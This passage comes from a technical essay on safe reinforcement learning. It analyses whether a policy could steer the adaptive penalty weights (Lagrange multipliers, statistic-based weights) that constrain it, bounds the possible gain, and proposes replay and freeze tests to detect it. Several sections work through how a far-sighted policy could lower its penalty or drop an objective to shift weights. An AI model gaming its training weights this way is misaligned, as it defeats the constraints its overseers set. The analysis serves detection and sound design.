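OmniSafe's training loop is closest to the last row, because each policy update is computed as if the current λ were permanent. An agent of the kind in the middle row would try to preserve its current λ. While λ is above zero, it could do that only by keeping its cost exactly at the limit, which would be harmless.

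For the agent that ignores later changes, the argument requires that the reward function not affect the environment directly and that the reward depend on the state of the environment, not on the reward settings. For the agent that foresees later changes, the settings must also reveal nothing about how the environment works. People can break the first condition without noticing, for example by giving a robot easier tasks whenever λ stays high. λ then affects the environment as well as the reward, so an agent that planned far enough ahead could have a reason to raise it even if it judged the results by its current reward.

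A policy that ignores the future can still change its later rewards as a side effect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies AI systems whose rewards come from people with changeable preferences. In one example, a recommender that looks only one step ahead always chooses clickbait because it earns the most right away, although it makes users distrust later recommendations. A longer horizon would discourage this, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. In another example, turning a user into a conspiracy theorist reduces reward by 100 at the first step and adds 100 at each later one, so the system gains from it only if it looks at least three steps ahead.

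Judging everything by the initial reward has a similar gap. Carroll and colleagues describe a man who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial wish encourages him to become a poet, which changes his preferences. By their definition, a system has an incentive to influence rewards whenever every optimal policy makes the rewards develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. This is much broader than steering. A policy that exceeds its limit for immediate reward also raises λ, but the rise in λ is not why training favoured the violation.

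Opryshko and colleagues turned the argument into a filter. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the learner briefly trains two copies of itself, one with the experience and one without. It scores both copies with its current estimate of future reward and keeps the experience only if the first scores at least as well as the second. If the estimate is never off by more than ε, the first copy's true performance can be at most 2ε worse than the second's when the experience is accepted. The learner first needs examples free of reward hacking, because without them it could not tell hacking from progress. With a multiplier λ, the filter would also have to estimate reward and cost separately, because otherwise it could treat an ordinary change in λ as a suspicious reward.

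### Has a policy ever steered its weights?

No published experiment appears to show a policy learning to steer a Lagrange multiplier or a weight computed from reward statistics. The closest case is one of the gridworlds that Opryshko and colleagues used to test their filter. Diamonds earned 1 point and rocks lost 1, but a switch changed the observed reward for a rock to +10. The ordinary learner exploited the switch to change a reward weight, while the learner with the filter did about as well as one trained on the true reward. However, the switch was part of the environment and raised the observed reward within the same episode, which a multiplier that changes only between updates cannot do.

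No cases of steering have been reported, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the usual experiments on adaptive weights were not designed to detect it. Even where the training algorithm gives no credit for steering, a model that knows how it is trained might use that knowledge to steer.

A direct test could compare a policy trained with a multiplier λ that adapts to its behavior against a second policy trained with a recording of the first one's λ values. Both would face the same λ at every update, but only the first could influence it. A learner that responds only to the current λ should behave the same way in both cases, including any oscillations, apart from random variation. If the first policy consistently gave up more reward to reduce its cost than the second did at the same λ, and then violated the constraint more once λ had fallen, that would be evidence of steering.

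## How much could a policy gain by steering its weights?

A policy that could steer a Lagrange multiplier would gain very little if training scored it on the full Lagrangian, but it could gain a lot if training scored it on reward minus λ times cost, as common libraries do. There is no comparable bound on the gain for weights computed from reward statistics. All of this assumes that training credits the policy for its effect on later weights, which standard updates do not do.

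### The multiplier as an opponent

The Lagrangian defines a zero-sum game between the policy and the multiplier, in which whatever one gains the other loses. The multiplier is updated by gradient descent, a standard no-regret algorithm. A learner's regret is the gap between its total result and that of the best single choice in hindsight. "No-regret" means that the gap per round goes to zero over a long game, provided the step size suits the game's length. Because the game is zero-sum, a limit on the multiplier's regret also limits how much the policy can gain at the multiplier's expense.

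Let λ start at zero, let V\* be the best return within the limit, and let G be the largest violation in size, positive or negative. Since λ\* is not negative, clipping λ at zero can only bring it closer to λ\*, so each update satisfies

(λ_{t+1} − λ\*)² ≤ (λ_t − λ\*)² + 2αg_t(λ_t − λ\*) + α²g_t².

When these inequalities are added up over T rounds, the squared distances cancel except for the first and the last. What remains is

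sum of (λ\* − λ_t)g_t ≤ λ\*²/(2α) + αG²T/2.

The policy's Lagrangian payoff at λ_t is its payoff at λ\* plus (λ\* − λ_t)g_t, and no policy earns more than V\* at λ\*. Therefore

total payoff ≤ T·V\* + λ\*²/(2α) + αG²T/2.

In the two-policy example, λ\* = 0.5 and G = 1. With α = 0.035 and T = 1,000, the two extra terms are 3.6 and 17.5. The policy can beat the constrained optimum of 500 by at most about 21, or 0.021 a round, even if it can use the multiplier's exact update rule.

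Real costs are on a larger scale, and the last term grows with the square of the violation. With violations of up to 25, it is 0.035 × 625 / 2 ≈ 10.9 a round, which needn't be small next to the return. OmniSafe's order of steps removes this term. It updates λ from a batch before scoring that batch, so a violation raises the price that the policy pays for it. The same algebra then limits the total excess to λ\*²/(2α), however long training lasts. (The derivation needs the plain update and does not cover Adam.)

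### Foresight adds little to the Lagrangian payoff

A learner with no foresight earns at least V\* in every round, because the best policy at any λ does at least that well. In the example, it also gets nearly all of the possible excess over V\*. Suppose λ is α/2 below λ\*. The learner plays A, which earns 1 − λ = 0.5 + α/2 and raises λ to α/2 above λ\*. Then it plays B, which earns λ, again 0.5 + α/2, and λ drops back. The learner therefore earns α/2 = 0.0175 more than V\* in each round.

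Starting from λ = 0, the short-sighted learner plays A for 15 rounds and then alternates. Its total after 1,000 rounds is 521.070 and the bound is 521.071, so planning could add at most a thousandth of a point.

*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves the general result that, in a zero-sum game, a player who picks the best response in each round falls short of the best long-range plan by at most the learner's regret bound.

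A policy can still earn more than the value of the game. If λ can only range from 0 to 1, the two-policy game becomes a version of matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and 0. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) analyses the usual version, with payoffs of 1 and −1, for a learner that uses multiplicative weights, another no-regret algorithm. A player who alternates between two actions earns about η/2 a round above the value of the game, where η is the learner's step size. The paper's upper bound has the same form as the one for the multiplier, with a one-time term proportional to 1/η and a term of η/2 for each round.

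*No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that a well-informed opponent can collect both kinds of excess from a family of learners that includes gradient methods. In random games, the alternating strategy works with high probability. But the guaranteed amount shrinks with the sixth power of the size of the payoff table, so it is tiny in large games.

Even the α/2 a round may disappear if the opponent also learns by gradient descent. Bailey and Piliouras proved in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) that when both players learn this way and have two actions each, total regret grows only in proportion to √T at any fixed step size.

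### What changes when the code drops λd

The libraries train on r − λc and leave out λd, the credit for permitted cost, so a learner that can influence λ benefits from lowering it.

The table compares two ways of alternating between A and B, with averages per round.

| Where λ stays | Reward | Cost | Lagrangian | Reward − λ × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around λ\* (0.4825 and 0.5175) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5175 | 0.0175 |
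| Near zero (0 and 0.035) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5175 | 0.5 |

The level of λ makes no difference to the full Lagrangian. On the score the code uses, keeping λ near zero earns 0.5 a round, whereas both policies score 0 at the equilibrium value of λ. Since λd is never negative, the score cannot exceed the Lagrangian, so the upper bound of 0.521 a round applies to it too. In general, a policy could gain about λ\*d per round. In the robot example with the imperfect sensor, where λ\* was 2 and the limit d was 25, that would be 50 per episode.

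A policy can lower λ while giving up almost no reward. At λ = 0.49, playing A and then B earns 0.02. Playing B first lowers λ to 0.455, and A then earns 0.09. A learner whose return includes the reward from just one extra round would therefore prefer to comply first.

The reward and cost columns show that the steering policy takes the same actions in the same proportions as the short-sighted one; only the penalty is smaller. It also avoids the 15 rounds of violations that the short-sighted learner starts with. Putting λd back into the score would remove the incentive to steer and leave ordinary policy updates unchanged in expectation.

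Economists know this incentive from markets. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025) studies a planner who hands out a scarce resource, such as computing time, and uses multipliers as prices to stay within long-term budgets. Far-sighted agents can consume less now to lower the resource's later price. In simulations, the standard primal-dual method led agents trained by Q-learning to over-report how much they valued the resource. Over-reporting also wins more of the resource straight away, so the result does not show whether the agents were trying to move the price. Part of the remedy is to freeze the multipliers for long stretches, so that an agent must accept losses from misreporting for a whole stretch to shift the next price.

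### Steering cannot buy much extra cost

The inequality behind the average-iterate guarantees also binds a far-sighted policy, because it assumes nothing about how the policy chooses its actions. Over any stretch of training with the plain update,

total violation ≤ (final λ − initial λ) / α.

The average constraint therefore still holds in the long run, as long as λ stays bounded without being capped. A policy can keep λ low only by keeping the measured cost down.

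A far-sighted policy can gain a little more at the end of training, when a higher λ no longer matters. Suppose it alternates with λ near zero for 992 rounds and plays A in the last eight. It gains about 2 points, λ ends at 0.28, and the total violation is 0.28 / 0.035 = 8.

The floor at zero keeps a policy from using past good behaviour to offset later violations. Without it, 500 rounds of B would push λ to −17.5, and the policy could then play A for 500 rounds with λ still below zero, rewarded for every unit of cost. With the floor, the total violation over any later stretch is at most λ at the end of that stretch divided by α, however well the policy behaved before.

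A cap on λ works in the opposite direction. At the cap, a violation no longer raises λ, so the policy never has to make up for it. A cap of 0.4 is too low to deter the short-sighted learner, which plays A forever, at twice the cost limit, because A still earns 0.2 a round and B earns 0. The far-sighted learner respects the limit, because alternating between A and B while λ is near zero earns 0.5 a round.

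Even a cap well above λ\* can fail if one large violation can raise λ to the cap. For example, a third policy, C, could have a reward of 30.5 and a cost of 61. Its reward per unit of cost is the same as A's, so λ\* is still 0.5. Without a cap, playing C once raises λ by 2.1, and bringing λ back down takes 60 rounds of B. With a cap of 1, λ can't rise above 1. In the table, the short-sighted learner plays C as soon as doing so is worthwhile at the current λ, and the far-sighted learner waits until λ is zero.

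| Cap | Learner | Rounds per use of C | Average cost | Reward − λ × cost, per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Short-sighted | 61 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| None | Far-sighted | 61 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Short-sighted | 16 | 3.8 | 0.10 |
| 1 | Far-sighted | 30 | 2.0 | 1.02 |

The cap on λ does more damage than the learner's foresight. Both learners exceed the limit of 1, and the short-sighted one exceeds it by more because it doesn't wait for λ to fall. Caps are common in the methods described earlier, such as the budget multipliers of Lamb and colleagues. Designers who use one should compare it with both the largest single update and the λ they expect to need.

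### Games that are not zero-sum

Without λd, the policy's gain is no longer the multiplier's loss, so the game between them is general-sum. No-regret learning offers much less protection in such games. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) ask how much an "optimizer" who knows the learner's rule can earn. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the optimizer could get by committing to one fixed mixture of actions and letting the learner respond as well as possible.

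Many no-regret algorithms are mean-based, which means they almost never choose an action whose accumulated payoff is far behind another's. Deng and colleagues construct a game in which an optimizer can exploit this behavior. Each cell below gives the optimizer's payoff and then the learner's, with 0.01 replacing the small positive number in their game.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
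| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. If the optimizer plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the optimizer loses 2. Otherwise, no column gives the optimizer a positive average payoff.

Suppose the optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that picks whichever action has the highest total so far. Halfway through, the learner's totals are 5 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. Left loses its lead after five rounds of Bottom. Middle is now the best action, but its total needs the whole second half to return to zero. The learner therefore plays Right for about 495 rounds, and the optimizer earns 2 in each, or about 990 in total. The gain grows in proportion to the length of the game.

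The learner has no regret by the ordinary measure, since no single action would have beaten its total of about zero. But it does have swap regret, which measures how much it would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. Playing Middle in place of Right would have earned it 495. Deng and colleagues prove that if the learner's swap regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the optimizer cannot gain more than the Stackelberg value, apart from a vanishing amount per round.

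Conversely, Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) show in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that for any learner that can incur a swap regret of R, there is a game in which an optimizer earns R/2 more than the Stackelberg value. Low swap regret is therefore both necessary and sufficient to guarantee that an optimizer can't earn much more than that value, although the protection may take effect very slowly, as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out.

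A single multiplier with a cap does not have this problem. Payoffs are linear in λ, so any value between zero and the cap is equivalent to a mixture of those two extremes, and the multiplier effectively has two actions. Deng and colleagues show that with two actions, no-regret learning already implies no swap regret. In the original two-policy game with a cap of 1, the Stackelberg value is 0.5, because the policy can commit to the even mixture, which meets the limit exactly and lets λ stay at zero. Alternating between the two policies while λ is near zero already earns that much. The result requires steps that are small relative to the cap, which is why policy C could earn 1.02. With several constraints, the multipliers together have more than two extreme settings, so the theorem no longer applies.

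Results on auctions with budgets are closer to how multipliers are used in practice. In *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions*, Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026) study two advertisers who bid against each other in T rounds of second-price auctions, where the winner pays the other's bid. One advertiser multiplies its value for each item by a factor and adjusts the factor in proportion to its over- or underspending. The other knows this and plans ahead. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos prove that the planner gains at most an amount of order T^(2/3) over a Stackelberg benchmark adapted to budgets. Ignoring constants, that is 1% of T when T is one million. The proof assumes that whenever the first advertiser's value for an item is positive, it is not extremely small compared with the planner's. Without that assumption, the gain can be almost proportional to T.

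Such a simple rule is not always enough in games with budgets. Fikioris and colleagues note that no deterministic learner is safe in general. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) instead uses calibrated forecasts, which are predictions whose probabilities match how often the predicted events happen.

### Could a policy find the best way to steer?

In large games, finding a nearly optimal plan can be infeasible. In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) study an optimizer facing multiplicative weights. They prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a plan that falls short of the best one by at most a small fixed amount per round, unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extend this result to mean-based learners in general and to optimizers that may randomise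 in their 2026 paper on complexity.

This is not reliable protection, because the proofs concern the worst case and use games whose number of actions grows with the number of rounds. A single multiplier, by contrast, is one number that follows a known formula, and the best plan in the two-policy game is little more than alternating near zero. *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control* (2024) identifies games in which steering a gradient-descent learner is a tractable control problem. In the simplest of them, the optimizer's reward depends only on what the learner does.

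The policy's ignorance of the update rule may be a better obstacle. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) shows that an optimizer that doesn't know the learner's payoffs cannot reach the Stackelberg value against every no-regret learner. It can if it knows enough about the update rule, for example that a learner with two actions always moves towards the better one, as a capped multiplier does.

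### Weights computed from reward statistics

None of these guarantees carries over to weights based on reward statistics. The regret bound works because the multiplier moves against the policy, and the bound on violations works because λ keeps a running total of how far the policy is over or under a limit. A weight such as one divided by the standard deviation is recomputed for each batch, so it keeps no running total, and nothing makes it move against a policy that exploits it.

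SAW, a rule from He and colleagues, weights each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean. Suppose a model succeeds at format 95% of the time and at correctness 50% of the time. The raw weights are 0.23 for format and 1 for correctness, and the weighted average of the two success rates is 0.58. If the model instead fails at correctness every time, that reward no longer varies and its weight drops to zero. Format then gets all the weight, and the average rises from 0.58 to 0.95.

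A learner credited for its effect on the weights would gain 0.37 in every batch by giving up on correctness, for as long as training lasted. A multiplier that enforced a success rate of at least 50% would rise by 0.5α in each such batch until failing no longer increased the learner's reward.

The target-based rule of Qian and colleagues comes closest to having a similar safeguard. Each shortfall multiplies the weight by slightly more than 1, so the logarithm of the weight approximately records past shortfalls. This record limits the total shortfall only while the weight stays between its minimum and maximum. At the maximum, further shortfalls don't change the weight, just as further violations don't change a multiplier at its cap.

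## Would fixed weights avoid the problem?

A policy cannot influence a fixed weight, so it has no incentive to try. Fixing the weight also removes the feedback loop that makes the multiplier and the policy oscillate. But it does not prevent harm that is hidden by averaging or not captured by the cost signal, and someone has to find the right value for the weight. In experiments, even carefully chosen fixed weights often missed the cost limit by more than adaptive ones did.

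### Twenty-five fixed weights on eight tasks

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well a fixed multiplier performs after a search for the best value. The March 2026 revision covers eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In four, a simple robot has to navigate safely, and in the other four, simulated legged robots have to run without exceeding a speed limit.

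For each task, the researchers trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds per value. From the smoothed results they read off λ\*, here the value at which the average cost meets the limit. They then compared policies trained at λ\* with policies trained using the plain multiplier update and PID control, at two cost limits per task. In total, the experiments took 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

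The right weight, λ\*, varied widely across tasks and cost limits. At a cost limit of 25, it was 0.73 for pushing a box and 4.33 for pressing buttons. Tightening the limit to 10 raised these values to 2.24 and 7.95. For the one-legged hopper, loosening the limit from 25 to 400 lowered λ\* from 1.11 to 0.07. Differences in scale do not explain this range, because Spoor and colleagues had already rescaled the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient.

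The next table gives the results for the running tasks, with the average return first and the average cost in brackets.

| Task | Limit | Fixed λ\* | Plain multiplier | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 (6.3) | 1,683 (24.5) | 1,444 (26.6) |
| Hopper | 400 | 1,980 (429) | 1,683 (358) | 1,713 (347) |
| Walker | 25 | 2,669 (3.0) | 3,128 (22.6) | 3,132 (29.8) |
| Walker | 400 | 4,334 (410) | 3,400 (382) | 4,089 (418) |
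| Half-cheetah | 25 | 2,862 (4.8) | 2,746 (22.3) | 2,965 (16.8) |
| Half-cheetah | 400 | 4,089 (284) | 2,940 (315) | 3,366 (387) |
| Ant | 25 | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8) | 3,332 (18.6) |
| Ant | 400 | 4,023 (506) | 2,727 (323) | 2,204 (377) |

Among the methods that kept the average cost within the limit, the plain multiplier had the highest reward in four rows, PID in three and the fixed weight in one. Some of these margins are smaller than the variation between runs.

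The fixed weight was also bad at bringing cost close to the limit. At a limit of 25, its cost ended between 0.5 and 6.3, so the policies gave up return for more safety than the limit required. The plain multiplier ended within 3 of that limit every time. At a limit of 400, the fixed weight exceeded the limit in three of four tasks. In the half-cheetah task at that limit, its cost averaged 284 with a standard deviation of 428. Since costs cannot be negative, some runs must have ended far over the limit and others far under it, all at the same λ. Ties at λ\* would produce this pattern.

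In the goal-reaching task with a limit of 10, PID earned far more return than its competitors, but only by breaking the limit. The controller probably raised λ too slowly to prevent this, although the result resembles exploitation. λ started at 1, the integral gain was 0.0001, and training allowed 1,750 updates. For λ to reach the λ\* of 4.67, the violations had to add up to about 36,700, an average of 21 over the limit for the entire run. Spoor and colleagues tested only this one PID setting, so their results are weak evidence of what a well-tuned controller could do.

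The study's first version covered only the four navigation tasks. The plain multiplier matched the best fixed weight in two of them and beat it in the other two, which Spoor and colleagues attribute to a very different learning path. In those runs λ started at 0.001, so the policy could learn the task with almost no penalty before λ rose. A fixed λ\* penalises a policy from the first step, when it cannot yet do anything useful. If that is the reason, a preset schedule that starts low and rises might work as well, and the policy could not influence the schedule.

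### The 2019 benchmark had no fixed penalty

The original Safety Gym benchmark helped make multipliers popular. Ray and colleagues compared them with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which recalculates the penalty coefficient from scratch at every policy update. The table shows averages over the 18 constrained tasks as a share of what unconstrained PPO reached.

| Method | Return | Violation |
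|---|---|---|
| PPO with a multiplier | 24% | 2.6% |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 33% | 1.8% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% |

CPO builds on TRPO, an older relative of PPO. Ray and colleagues blamed CPO's violations on approximation errors, and OpenAI noted that the result overturned an earlier finding. But the benchmark did not include a fixed penalty, so its results show only that one adaptive rule enforced limits better than another. The case against fixed penalties rested on argument and earlier work.

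Return fell most on the four-legged robot, where PPO with a multiplier earned essentially none. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), adding a multiplier to a multi-agent version of PPO brought the average cost below 1 in five of seven running tasks, but the return there was only 28% to 57% of the unconstrained return. Adaptive weights can therefore be too strict, as fixed ones can.

### What the search costs

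Spoor and colleagues found λ\* by brute force, which took 250 runs per task, or roughly 5,750 hours of processor time. Ten runs with an adaptive multiplier took about 230 hours. The sweep, however, gives a weight for every cost limit at once, and a designer who needs only one limit can search with fewer runs. In an example from *Position*, a network had to set half of its parameters to zero. Repeatedly halving the search interval found an acceptable coefficient after seven training runs, while a constrained method needed one.

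An adaptive multiplier still needs a step size, but the step size is easier to choose than a fixed weight. In a second example, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. The researchers tried the same 20 values, spread over six orders of magnitude, as fixed weights and as step sizes for a multiplier. Fifteen of the step sizes brought the average to within a percentage point of 70%, but none of the fixed weights did. The 14 smallest weights gave an average of 54% or less, and the six largest gave 75% or more. The paper concedes that a finer search would probably have found a weight that worked.

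Sometimes no fixed weight works. Suppose a model has one parameter x between 0° and 90°, and training should make cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The correct answer is 30°. With a fixed weight w, training minimises cos x + w sin x, which is lowest at 90° if w is below 1 and at 0° if w is above 1. At w = 1, 0° and 90° both score 1, which is better than the 1.37 at 30°. A plain multiplier does not converge here, but one with a strong enough proportional term converges to 30°.

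In reinforcement learning, a policy can usually escape this trap by randomising, unless its network cannot represent the mixture.

These arguments apply to hard limits. If the designer only wants less of something and nobody can name a limit, a fixed weight may describe the goal better than a constraint.

### Penalising only the excess

*Certifiable Safe RLHF*, from October 2025, avoids some of these difficulties with a different kind of fixed penalty. It replaces the multiplier of Safe RLHF with the objective

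average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − limit),

where λ stays constant. This is called a hinge penalty, because it is flat up to the limit and then rises in a straight line. Going further below the limit earns nothing.

The change resolves the tie in the two-policy example. If the learner plays A with probability p, its score is p up to p = 1/2 and p − λ(2p − 1) beyond that. For any λ above 1/2, the even mixture is the single best choice. The designer now only has to exceed λ\*, rather than hit it exactly. *Position* explicitly excludes penalties of this kind from its criticism of fixed weights.

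The effective weight still depends on the policy's results, because each policy update gives the cost a weight of λ when the average is over the limit and zero when it is not. This is much like a capped multiplier that jumps straight to its cap or to zero. But the weight does not depend on earlier rounds, so complying in one round does not reduce the penalty for violations in the next, and the policy gains nothing by trying to steer the weight. Near the limit, the switching may make the policy jitter.

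The researchers dropped the adaptive multiplier because it makes training unstable and needs tuning, and because the classic theorems provide guarantees only for an average over training.

The paper offers a certificate in place of those guarantees. If every reward has absolute value at most R_max, and λ is at least R_max/ε, then the best policy under the hinge penalty exceeds the limit by at most ε and gets at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit. In the proof, a policy that exceeds the limit by more than ε incurs a penalty greater than R_max, so its score is below zero. A policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so its score equals its reward, which the proof assumes is at least zero.

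That last step fails if rewards can be negative, which the theorem allows. Suppose the only safe answer has a reward of −1, and an unsafe one has a reward of 1 and exceeds the limit by 0.15. With R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires λ = 10. The unsafe answer then scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is higher than the safe answer's −1, even though it exceeds the limit by more than ε. Doubling the required λ fixes the proof.

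Other assumptions are harder to fix. The certificate applies to the best possible policy, and nobody can check whether training a language model has produced that policy. In practice, the researchers chose a moderate λ by experiment, without calculating R_max. The limit also applies to the average score from a cost model. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a very safe answer cannot offset as much harm as in Safe RLHF. But with a limit of 0.5, half of the answers could still score 1 if the others scored 0.

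The method also uses a new cost model, trained on absolute labels (safe or unsafe) instead of comparisons. To separate the effects of the two changes, the researchers trained a model with each combination, and people judged the models' answers.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Hinge | 70.3% | 63.0% |
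| New | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Hinge | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The hinge raised the share of safe answers by 6 percentage points with the old cost model and by 18 with the new one. An accurate signal seems to matter at least as much as the rule for setting the weight. In a separate comparison on 1,172 prompts, people judged the full method's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 677 cases and more harmful in 455.

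These results favour the hinge, but they do not show that adaptation was the problem. Switching to the hinge removes both the moving weight and the credit for very safe answers, and the table does not include a model with an ordinary fixed penalty. Another test compared different weights. With λ between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around a model's safeguards) remained unsafe. With λ fixed at 30, the cost model rated every answer safe, but helpfulness dropped sharply. Because the fixed weight was also at least three times as large, this test cannot separate the effect of fixing the weight from the effect of increasing it.

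### Tests that separate exploitation from instability

The obvious experiment is to freeze λ late in training and keep training the policy. If the cost keeps swinging, changes in λ were not responsible. If the swings stop, they depended on the feedback loop between λ and the policy, but this doesn't show whether the policy was steering λ, because ordinary oscillation and steering both need that loop. A jump in cost after the freeze is also ambiguous, because it can happen without steering. In the two-policy example, a learner with no foresight switches permanently to A if λ is frozen just below 1/2, and to B if it is frozen just above. Training several copies of the policy, each with λ frozen at a different value around its average, would at least reveal such a tie between policies.

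It is more informative to train a fresh policy on the λ values recorded from another run, ideally one with a different random seed. The table shows the results of this replay test for the two-policy example with a step size of 0.035.

| Source of the schedule | λ alternates between | Average cost in the original run | Average cost in the replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner without foresight | 0.4825 and 0.5175 | 1 | 1 |
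| Learner that steers | 0 and 0.035 | 1 | 2 |

The fresh learner in the second row plays A in every round because the penalty is too low to give it a reason to comply. Steering therefore appears as unusually good behaviour for the current penalty, which is easy to miss when looking for misbehaviour. Real runs are noisier. A live multiplier corrects for random variation in its own run, but a replayed one does not, so replays would scatter more widely around the limit. The evidence for steering would be a consistent shift in one direction over many seeds. The same experiment could test the explanation for the adaptive runs that beat the best fixed weight. If replays did equally well, the rising schedule would account for the improvement.

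The late freeze and the replay are only proposals here, but Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) tested a method similar to the freeze in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. Their policy's parameters stay constant during use, and a multiplier makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. Using the same network, they compared a multiplier that adapts after every episode with fixed multipliers. In four of five environments, the adaptive multiplier led to a lower average cost than a fixed one chosen on training tasks. In the fifth, a four-legged robot with a hidden speed limit, it led to a higher cost and a higher return.

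Compared with no multiplier, the adaptive multiplier in that environment also reduced the share of episodes over budget from 21.0% to 18.4%, but the average excess rose from 1.56 to 2.23. The policy had learned by imitating a teacher, with λ at zero throughout, so training had never rewarded it for influencing λ, although fewer but larger violations could easily be mistaken for a policy gaming its weight.

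A third kind of test, which researchers have already run, scores the true cost separately from the signal that drives the weight. Wu, Tang and colleagues did this when they checked their critics against actual episodes, and the human reviews in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* serve the same purpose. On 1,000 prompts, the new cost model passed 898 answers from the policy trained against it, and people judged 56 of those unsafe. It passed 786 answers from the Safe RLHF policy, which had never trained against it, and people judged 72 of those unsafe. If the first policy had learned to exploit the cost model's errors, more of its unsafe answers should have passed than the second policy's. However, people reviewed only answers that the cost model had passed, so the reviews don't show what share of all unsafe answers it missed.
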